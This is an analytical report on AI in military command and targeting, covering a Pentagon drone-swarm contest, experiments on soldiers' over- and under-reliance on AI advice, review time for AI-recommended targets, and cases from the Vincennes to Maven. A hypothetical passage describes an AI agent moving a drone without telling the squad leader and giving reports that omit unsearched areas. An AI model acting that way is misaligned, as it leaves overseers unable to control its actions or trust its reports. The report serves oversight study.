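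The software has to accept orders by voice, text or touch and turn them into instructions for vehicles from different manufacturers. One sample order in the guidance to companies, quoted by Breaking Defense, tells vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To carry that out, the software has to locate the line and determine what counts as a threat, possibly after losing contact with the person who gave the order. The guidance requires the system to work with an intermittent connection and to show operators realistically what they can still control, "preventing false assumptions of control". It also says the software may eventually have to run without cloud access.

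The contest has five phases, according to *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. It starts with software alone and moves to live vehicles. Later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", so the drones may eventually attack targets.

SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were among the companies selected. Two successful bids from defence companies, one led by Applied Intuition, named OpenAI as a partner. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* also lists Palantir. Anthropic proposed using its Claude model to translate a commander's intent and coordinate the drones, without autonomous targeting, but the Pentagon did not select it. Google was selected but withdrew on 11 February. The official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg show that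 the decision followed an internal ethics review. A Google spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective.

Two people familiar with OpenAI's role in a US drone swarm trial told Bloomberg that the company's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). They said it would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. The Decoder reported that several defence officials wanted generative AI in general limited to translation.

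With this limit, the translator can produce only a fixed set of commands, which makes it easier to check than one that flies the drone. But a permitted command can still contain the wrong target. If a commander says "hit that building" and the translator passes on the coordinates of a house instead of the barn the commander meant, it has in effect changed the target, though it has no authority over targeting. How much the limit protects depends on whether the translator also matches phrases to places, and on whether a person sees the result before a drone acts on it.

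The contest was meant to last about six months. On 19 November, more than ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme and would publish the results when the contest ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). A Navy SEAL helping to run the wider unmanned-systems effort said it was building capabilities that "cut operator workload". The announcement included no workload measurements or error rates to support this.

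### The Army's trials of Anura

Soldiers have already used Anura, a simpler product made by Primordial Labs. In *US Army to test UAS, UGV voice control through experimental units*, Roaten reports watching operators fly two types of small drone by voice at a demonstration in Virginia, the way Army special forces use the software. The company planned to connect Anura to three types of small drone in formations of the 10th Mountain and 3rd Infantry Divisions, and said it might add ground vehicles. It also said the Army had at least 8,000 licences for 2025.

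That number shows serious interest from the Army, but licences for experiments and training do not show how often soldiers use the software or how well it works. Roaten's report predates the divisional trials and contains no results. To judge whether Anura suits a squad leader, a tester would need to know how many orders it gets wrong when soldiers whisper, shout or run, and how many radio messages soldiers miss while talking to it.

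### Giving orders to an agent

With Anura, a soldier can give an order to a particular drone. Terrill reported that Rivet has proposed having soldiers give orders to an AI agent instead, meaning software that works toward a goal over several steps, choosing each step itself. A squad leader could then say, "Find out if anyone is behind the barn," instead of directing each drone.

This would save her several orders, and the agent could try another angle if a tree blocked the view. But she would no longer see how it divided the work. Perhaps drone one has been watching the road on her instructions, and the agent moves it to the barn to get a second view. A minute later, she hears that nobody is at the barn. The report may be correct, but the road is now unwatched and she doesn't know it. A read-back of her order would not have helped, because the agent had understood it.

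The agent's report can also leave things out. "Nobody behind the barn" could mean that both drones searched the whole area, or that one drone saw half of it before its link failed. If the agent issues ten instructions to the drones and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right (an illustrative figure), the chance that all ten are right is about 90 per cent. A good agent would notice and correct some of its errors, so the result could be better. But the squad leader would have trouble telling a good agent from a bad one, because both could give her the same short answer.

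Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said at the contest's launch that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". Breaking Defense reports that the software is also meant to adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask for instructions. These aims are in tension because the squad leader may not know about changes the software makes without asking. If it reported every change, she would have to supervise each drone again.

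A workable compromise is for the agent to report only changes that affect something she has already ordered or put someone at risk. Before moving drone one, it would tell her that the road would be unwatched and wait for a yes. It could choose the drones' heights and camera angles without telling her. Its reports should state what the drones covered, as in "nobody seen, north side not searched", and she should be able to call up the video. A log of her words, the agent's instructions and the drones' acknowledgements would help investigators find where an order went wrong.

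The wording of a soldier's order to an armed drone can decide who chooses the target. If she says "hit the truck in the yard", she has chosen it, but "stop anyone coming up the track" leaves the choice to the AI agent. Under the Pentagon's directive, a system that could carry out the second order with lethal force and no further approval would probably count as an autonomous weapon, even though a soldier gave the order.

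## Measuring whether soldiers rely on AI too much or too little

When an AI agent reports that nobody is behind the barn, the squad leader can accept the report or send a soldier to check. Either choice could be a mistake, depending on whether the report is correct. To measure whether she relies on the AI too much or too little, a tester needs data on many such choices, including whether each report was correct and some evidence of what she would have decided without the AI.

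### Recording her answer before and after the advice

The most direct way to get that evidence is to ask her twice:

1. She looks at a truck and says whether it is hostile.
2. The headset shows its label.
3. She gives a final answer, which may differ from the first.

Suppose, for illustration, that she does this for 200 trucks. Her first answer is right for 160 of them and the label is right for 160, though not always the same ones. For 136 trucks the label agrees with her first answer, and she keeps it. The other 64 show how she handles disagreement:

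| | She switches to the label's answer | She keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Label right, first answer wrong (32 trucks) | 24: useful correction | 8: algorithm aversion |
| Label wrong, first answer right (32 trucks) | 16: automation bias | 16: justified rejection |

Each error rate needs its own denominator. A wrong label could mislead the soldier only on the 32 trucks that she had judged correctly and the AI had mislabelled. This happened on 16 of them, so her rate of automation bias is 50 per cent. She could reject useful advice only on the 32 trucks that she had misjudged and the AI had labelled correctly. She did so on 8, so her rate of aversion is 25 per cent.

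If the tester divided by all 200 trucks instead, the rates would be 8 and 4 per cent, and she would look like a careful user. Those rates also depend on how often the software is right. If only half the labels were right and she treated them exactly as before, wrong labels would mislead her on 40 trucks instead of 16, and her apparent rate of automation bias would rise from 8 to 20 per cent.

The two rates also show whether the labels help. Let *h* be the share of first answers that are right and *m* the share of labels that are right, as before. Let *o* be her rate of automation bias and *u* her rate of aversion. If her errors and the software's are independent, the labels change her accuracy by

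*m*(1 − *h*)(1 − *u*) − (1 − *m*)*ho*.

With the figures above, this is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04, so the labels raise her accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent, even though she accepts half of the wrong labels that contradict her. A tester who cared only about automation bias could remove it by telling her to ignore the headset, but her accuracy would fall back to 80 per cent.

Asking a soldier to identify a truck before she sees the AI's label makes her look at it and commit to an answer. On patrol, the label would often appear before she had formed an opinion. A tester can instead skip the first answer, show soldiers a correct label, a wrong label or no label, and compare how often they decide correctly in each case. This is closer to real use, but it needs more trials because it doesn't show which decisions the label changed.

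Neither method detects errors of omission unless the tester includes dangers that the software misses. The squad leader cannot accept or reject a label that never appears, so the tester has to compare how often she spots an unmarked gunman with the headset on and with it off.

### How often people follow wrong advice

The target-identification experiment by Kahn and colleagues used the before-and-after method. It compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

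In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The text described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. The experimenters randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent).

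These denominators appear to include trials in which the AI's advice was right. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice. That makes about 519 trials, almost exactly the number analysed. If half of that advice was wrong, the cadets received wrong advice about 258 times and followed it 7.8 per cent of the time. On the same assumption, the public followed wrong advice 18.0 per cent of the time.

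Kahn and colleagues got nearly the same rates from a regression on 870 trials in which the AI was wrong. After adjusting for age, sex, accuracy during practice, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. These are better estimates of what happens when the software makes a mistake, but they still include trials in which the participant's first answer was already wrong, so the advice could not mislead them. Excluding those trials would raise both rates, and probably the public's more, because the public identified only 52 per cent of aircraft correctly during practice, while the cadets identified 77 per cent.

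A more serious problem is that the published figures for algorithm aversion seem too high. The paper counts cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. If the AI was right in only half of the trials, both groups must have "rejected" about nine in ten of its correct recommendations. That is hard to believe of people who could see they were being offered help with a difficult task. Most of them had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment therefore gives little support to their conclusion that aversion was equally common in both groups and much more common than automation bias.

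The difference in automation bias is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes it to training, but the study did not randomly assign cadets to training. The cadets knew more about AI than the public, yet in the regression neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets may have been more careful, or more used to identifying equipment.

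The samples also differ in timing, as the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when more people had seen chatbots make mistakes. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets took part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. No lives depended on the answers, and the design could not detect errors of omission. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

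The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when an aid was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two. Both kinds of aid were equally likely to be wrong in the experiment, so relying more on the extensively tested ones did not help the cadets tell good advice from bad, though it is sensible when such descriptions are accurate.

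The 702 civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to know its limits. As predicted, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI to 25 per cent in the middle, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most.

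But switching includes useful corrections as well as automation bias, so a person who switches 25 per cent of the time may be using the aid better than one who switches 16 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn's accuracy figures are more informative. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of its advice, with accuracy rising from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

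People who had done badly in practice also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who had identified none of the five practice aircraft switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had identified all five. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to listen to an aid that may be better, so some of the public's apparent over-reliance may have been reasonable given what they knew.

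Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found people much easier to sway. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each. A symbol on each photograph marked its location as holding enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot, which had told them it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

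When the robot disagreed, 135 students in a laboratory reversed their answers 58.3 per cent of the time, and 423 adults taking part online did so 67.3 per cent of the time. These rates include reversals of both right and wrong answers, so they do not measure automation bias as the table above defines it. But the robot's disagreement made both groups less accurate. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent on their first answers to 53.8 per cent on their final ones. The online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

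When the robot happened to agree with participants, they became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement gave no information about whether they were right. A squad leader who mistakes a farmer's truck for a hostile one could be similarly reassured by an AI label that repeats her mistake. A test that counted only changed answers would miss this effect.

The gap between these results and those of the aircraft survey is smaller than it looks. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after advice of any kind, but that figure includes answers the advice agreed with. Random advice on a two-way choice should contradict about half of first answers, so participants probably changed around 45 per cent of the answers that the advice contradicted.

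### When people resist the machine

Other experiments found no sign that people deferred to software. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

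Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The difference was largest when many civilians were at risk. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This is good evidence that officers treat AI and human analysts differently, because a general reluctance to bomb civilians would lower approval for both sources equally. It doesn't show that the officers were wrong to do so. Approving fewer strikes when the information comes from AI is caution if the AI is less reliable than the analysts, and aversion if it is equally reliable, but the approval rate would be the same in either case. An experimenter could judge whether the officers were wrong only from cases with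 a known right answer.

The finding of no automation bias has the same limit. It shows that the officers did not defer more to the AI than to human analysts, but not how often they would have approved a strike on the wrong house because the system recommended it. They could have relied too much on both the AI and the analysts, and slightly more on the analysts.

The experiments also tested explanations. When participants received more detailed information about the target, the gap between the AI and the human analysts disappeared. A commenter on Schneier on Security said the second experiment's scenarios showed three pieces of source data. According to the abstract, explanations also led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

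This gives designers a reason to show the evidence behind a recommendation, but it does little to show that the resulting decisions are better. If officers approve more strikes after reading an explanation, some of the extra strikes may be mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or hard to follow. An experimenter could settle the question by attaching explanations to both right and wrong recommendations. A useful explanation would raise approval of the right ones and lower approval of the wrong ones.

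Trainee officers in Australia paid little attention to labels like those of image-recognition software, whether the labels were right or wrong. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked 81 trainees to play a gunner protecting a patrol from 500 metres away. Each watched twelve film clips in which a stranger holding a weapon, a camera or a phone appeared near a friendly soldier. The trainees moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect ones, and others had none.

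The first 54 trainees saw clear footage, and the labels made no significant difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees. Accuracy fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels again had no significant effect.

The series of blurred clips was too small to rule out an effect of the labels. The 27 trainees made only about 54 decisions with each kind of label in each of the two series. When about half of all decisions are right, a simple comparison needs a gap of roughly 19 percentage points to be statistically significant. In the blurred series, the modelled chance of a correct decision about an armed man in uniform was 90 per cent with a right label, 87 per cent with a wrong one and 70 per cent with none. These differences may be due to chance.

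The conclusion drawn from the Australian figures can also reverse depending on the denominator. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that trainees watching clear footage were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have shot. They infer that the trainees hesitated to shoot.

Their own model suggests the opposite. It estimates that trainees made the right decision 94 per cent of the time when a man in uniform carried a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time when he carried an unusually shaped camera, which means most of them shot the man with the camera. The figures are consistent if 96.1 per cent is the share of decisions to hold fire that were right and 68.9 per cent is the share of shots that were right. On that reading, nearly a third of the shots were at someone without a weapon, so the trainees were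 too quick to fire, at least when they did not recognise the object.

People may also resist a machine because of the kind of question it answers. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military settings, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. Participants advised by the robot often doubted its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another found it useful for intelligence but not for advice. These comments record what people thought of the robot, which may differ from what they did. Some participants agreed with its recommendation but gave their own reasons, so their decisions alone would have looked like reliance.

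### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things, which accounts for part of the disagreement:

| Experiment | Participants | What the experimenters compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | Answers before and after advice | Followed wrong advice about 8% and 18% of the time |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students and 423 online adults | Answers before and after random advice | Reversed 58% and 67% of contradicted answers |
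| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approval of strikes on AI and on human intelligence | Lower approval for AI, above all with high collateral damage |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Decisions with right, wrong and no labels | No significant effect of labels |

The best-supported explanation for the rest is how sure people were of their own answer. The Australian trainees could watch a man raise a rifle, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had to remember a symbol they had seen for a fraction of a second and could not look at again. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, suggests that the Australian trainees trusted what they saw more than the labels.

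The experiments suggest that people defer to a machine more when they are less sure of their own judgment. Students who held out against the robot had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 before it spoke, while those who gave in had rated theirs at 49. In the survey of 9,000 adults, people also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds. A squad leader is therefore likely to question the software's label on a truck in plain view but accept its label on a shape behind a hedge, where the software may also be less reliable.

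Dobos and colleagues also explain the Australian result by noting that the briefing warned trainees that labels could be wrong. This cannot be the whole explanation, because people followed the robot even though it too had told them it was fallible. A warning may matter more when people have an easy way to check. None of these experiments compared people who received the warning with people who did not, so its effect is unknown.

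Committing to an answer first clearly did not stop participants in the robot experiments from changing their minds. They rated their confidence in their first answers, then reversed most of those that the robot disputed. The Australian trainees, who gave no first answer, showed no measurable reliance on the labels. Committing first may still reduce reliance compared with seeing the advice straight away, but an experimenter would have to test both orders on the same task to show this.

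In the Israeli experiments, high stakes appear to make people more cautious about AI, since the gap between AI and human sources grew with the expected harm to civilians. Holbrook and colleagues showed their participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike and told them that mistakes would kill innocent people, yet the participants still followed random advice. High stakes therefore do not protect people from over-reliance when they are unsure. All of these stakes were imaginary, so it is unknown how real ones would change the results.

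Whether the machine recommends force or restraint also matters. In both robot experiments, participants were less willing to abandon the answer "civilian" than "enemy". A system that recommends strikes, like the one in the Israeli experiments, should therefore meet more resistance than one that recommends holding fire. This could explain some of the difference between the two sets of results, but probably not most of it, because the Israeli officers resisted strikes less when human analysts supplied the intelligence.

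Which error the squad leader is more likely to make depends on whether the headset labels a vehicle hostile or civilian. She may hesitate before firing on a farmer's truck that it marks as hostile, but she may more readily accept the label when it marks a hostile truck as civilian, and lead her soldiers into the open. A test that includes only false alarms would miss the second problem.

Giving a machine a voice or a body makes little difference to how often people defer to it, at least when they are identifying targets. Holbrook and colleagues found that students deferred to a life-sized robot in the room no more than to a projection of it. Online, participants reversed 65.1 per cent of their contradicted answers when a plain machine displayed its verdict as text, 68.9 per cent when the same machine spoke, and 67.9 per cent when a talking humanoid gave the verdict. Apparent intelligence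 mattered more, since people who rated the robot as more intelligent gave in to it more often.

An agent's apparent status may also affect trust. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 32 people guided simulated aircraft and could accept, reject or ignore an agent's routing advice. They trusted lower-ranked agents more. This is a reason to test the wording and manner of a headset that talks like a commander, although routing aircraft on a screen is very different from obeying an order under fire.

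The difference between surveys and simulations explains less than it might seem to. Holbrook and colleagues got similar results in a laboratory and online. The Australian simulation was more realistic than a questionnaire, but its trainees sat at a desk with a mouse and had no other tasks. Nobody has given the same task to the same kind of soldiers in both forms, so the effect of the setting is also a guess.

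The squad leader would face two conditions that all of these experiments lack. Participants did one task at a time, whereas complacency is most likely when several tasks compete for attention. They also had no chance to learn how reliable the machine was. In the aircraft and robot experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, and participants never found out when it had misled them. A soldier who has used a headset for months and seen it make few mistakes may check it far less than a cadet using an unfamiliar aid in a twelve-minute survey. If so, the cadets' 8 per cent is more likely to understate than overstate how often the squad leader would follow a wrong label while listening to the radio and looking for her soldiers.

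## Checking AI recommendations at the speed of operations

A squad leader may have only a few seconds to check an AI-generated label before acting on it. Reviewers at a headquarters have longer to check each recommended target, but they have less time for each one as the software produces more. Armies often respond to concerns about AI targeting by noting that a person approves each strike, but this approval protects against errors only to the extent that the person can catch them when hundreds or thousands of recommendations arrive in a day.

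### What time pressure does to reliance

People in a hurry tend to follow an aid more, and sometimes this improves their results. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes the best-known finding, from Rice and Keller (2009). When people with a highly reliable aid had plenty of time, they tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the recommendations and did as well as the aid or better.

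A little algebra shows how careful checking can do harm. As before, let *m* be the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the share of right ones that the reviewer accepts, and *r* the share of wrong ones that she rejects. Checking beats blind acceptance only if she throws out more wrong recommendations than right ones:

(1 − *m*)*r* > *m*(1 − *a*), or equivalently *r* / (1 − *a*) > *m* / (1 − *m*).

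If the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only if she is more than 19 times (95 ÷ 5) as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. A reviewer who rejects 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of the right ones has a ratio of only 12, so she lowers accuracy from 95 to about 93 per cent. If the aid is right 60 per cent of the time, a ratio above 1.5 is enough.

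In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and varied both the time allowed and the aid's reliability. Time pressure made people depend on the aid more. Their overall performance improved when the aid was highly reliable and suffered when it was not. Tunstall and Rice found that the benefit was smaller for targets that were easy to find.

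As with the earlier threshold for recommendations, the answer changes if some errors are worse than others. If approving a wrong target is ten times as bad as passing over a right one, the ratio a reviewer needs falls from 19 to 1.9, so the reviewer with a ratio of 12 is well worth having.

Habits formed under time pressure can also persist after the pressure eases. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students worked with an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time. Those who had learned to comply under pressure in a first session kept complying in a second, even when they had more time to overrule the aid. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, in which 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks of work. After one timed block,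 they behaved much the same with or without a time limit. Reviewers whom a headquarters trains during a rush may therefore also rush their checks when they have more time.

Swaroop and colleagues ran another experiment with 316 different people, who were either timed throughout or not timed at all. Participants followed a set of rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens, and the AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time. When the recommendation was on the screen from the start, time pressure made people more likely to give the AI's answer when it was wrong or second best. Under time pressure, people who had to answer before seeing the recommendation over-relied on it less but took longer. In the earlier experiment, answering first added about 17 seconds a puzzle under time pressure. The military experiments did not compare both orders on one task, as this one did,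 and its results give some support to making reviewers give their own answer before they see the AI's.

Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct first answer about 7 per cent of the time. A time limit made these errors larger but not more frequent, so a tester who only counted errors would have missed its effect. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

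The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people relied on automation less when time was short. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), people matching missiles to missions used the software more often under pressure, but their way of solving the problem did not change significantly, so using a tool more does not necessarily mean thinking less.

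*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a military approval task. Forty military aircrew flew a fast jet at low altitude in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds they received a proposal, presented as coming from an accompanying drone, with a picture and a sentence describing where the target lay relative to a reference point. They had ten seconds to say whether the sentence was correct, and half the sentences were incorrect.

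On the first flight, the aircrew checked every proposal but were wrong about half the time, no better than chance. After 45 minutes of practice at a desk, the trained group's error rate fell to 25 per cent, while the untrained group's was still 43 per cent. Everyone worked under a time limit, so the experiment does not show how many errors time pressure caused. It does show that a short approval window needs testing before anyone counts it as a safeguard, even when the aircrew are trained.

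### How much twenty reviewers can check

Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work ten hours a day. Together they have 200 hours, or 12,000 minutes. If the software makes 1,000 recommendations a day, a reviewer can spend 12 minutes on each. At 10,000 a day, that falls to 72 seconds. Both figures assume that nobody takes a break, attends a briefing or asks a colleague for a second opinion.

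| What the reviewer wants to know | In 12 minutes | In 72 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right building? | Compare the coordinates with a recent image and a map | See that the marker is on the building in the picture supplied |
| Is the intelligence current? | Find the last verification and look for newer images | Read the date, if the screen shows one |
| What is the evidence? | Open the main sources and see whether they are independent | Read the summary |
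| Are there civilians? | Search for schools and clinics nearby | See whether a warning appears |
| What if something looks odd? | Put one question to an analyst, if one is free | Reject it or set it aside |

A reviewer can check in 72 seconds whether the record is consistent with itself. Checking whether it is true takes information from outside the record. Twelve minutes is enough to get some of that information, but not to send a drone for another look or to watch a building for a day to see who goes in.

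Unnoticed errors can therefore grow faster than the number of recommendations. If 5 per cent are wrong, there are 50 errors among 1,000 recommendations and 500 among 10,000. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of them in 12 minutes but only 20 per cent in 72 seconds (guesses, again for illustration), 20 get through at the slower pace and 400 at the faster one, a twentyfold increase from ten times as many recommendations.

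The reviewers could instead glance at everything and examine a few cases properly. If *C* is the time available, *N* the number of recommendations, *q* the time for a glance and *T* the time for a full check, the number of full checks is

(*C* − *Nq*) / *T*.

If the team spends one minute glancing at each recommendation and 30 minutes on each full check, it can fully check about 367 of 1,000 recommendations, but only about 67 of 10,000. The software's confidence score is a poor guide for choosing those 67, because the score can be high even when an old record has made the recommendation wrong.

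Keeping review time at 12 minutes for each of 10,000 recommendations would take 200 reviewers. In the comparison described earlier, some of the labour that Maven saved the 18th Airborne Corps may have been people looking at the target. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026) that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small", though he gave no figure, and that mistakes will follow.

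### USS Vincennes and the data nobody read correctly

People who are short of time do not always follow the machine. On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's recollections with the data the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

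Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as rejecting a correct identification, but Aegis gave the crew an altitude and a code to interpret, not the label "airliner". Fogarty's team thought that stress and expectation had distorted how people read the data, and recommended making altitude easier to see on the ship's large displays. The crew therefore misread the system's data, which is different from algorithm aversion.

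The check that would have saved the airliner shot down by USS Vincennes was also quick. Comparing two altitude readings a few seconds apart would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. A display with an upward arrow might have helped the Vincennes crew more than extra time would have. The recorded climb is well established, and later arguments have mostly been about why the ship was there and how candid the Navy was about it.

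### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft because they trusted the system's classification of each as an incoming missile. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq.

The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes. The software's criteria for recognising a radar-seeking missile were too broad, the aircraft's identification signal was not working, and the battery lacked the communications that would have given its crew a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew had trained to react quickly and had about a minute to decide. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if they had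 waited.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the batteries' operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a war with heavy missile attacks, but in this one coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots defended. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even rare misclassifications are a serious problem, as with the overload detector described earlier.

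The crews relied too heavily on the system, but that was not their choice alone. People above them had set the classification criteria, the training and the procedure. A crew member who hesitated would have been going against all three, when she had a minute to decide and believed a missile was coming at her.

### Gospel, Lavender and the disputed seconds

The evidence on Israel's targeting software in Gaza is much weaker, because it consists mainly of anonymous testimony and official denials. Israel's army acknowledges using software to help produce targets. One system, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and another, Lavender, deals with people.

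In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing in +972 Magazine, quoted six Israeli intelligence officers who said that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew that roughly one in ten of the markings was wrong. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

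Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, conclude that the story of operators with only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect". On their account, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels human commanders were willing to accept. This moves responsibility up the chain of command. If commanders accept a lower confidence level, the list grows and includes more people by mistake, even if analysts follow the procedure perfectly.

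Lack of time is also an unlikely excuse. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours to review, roughly one day's work for the 20 reviewers in the earlier example. At 12 minutes each, the same team would need 37 days, and the war had lasted six months when Abraham's article appeared. The comparison is rough, since people move and someone has to check their location again before a strike. But if officers did spend 20 seconds on a name, somebody had probably decided that was enough.

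The failure was over-reliance under a policy that encouraged it if the officers' account is right, but mostly the policy itself if Kahn and colleagues are right. There is not enough public evidence to settle which, and there is even less on how often Gospel's recommendations were wrong.

### Maven and the school at Minab

The US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest known use of AI in targeting. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. O'Connor reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, or about 430 a day. At that rate, the illustrative team of 20 would have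 12 minutes for each target on the first day and about 28 minutes on an average day. Neither the real number of reviewers nor the number of recommendations they rejected is public.

On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, puts it at between 175 and 180 people. US officials have confirmed to several news organisations that American forces carried out the strike. Just Security notes that experts found missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to operate in this war. By late November, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry, so what is known about the cause comes from leaks.

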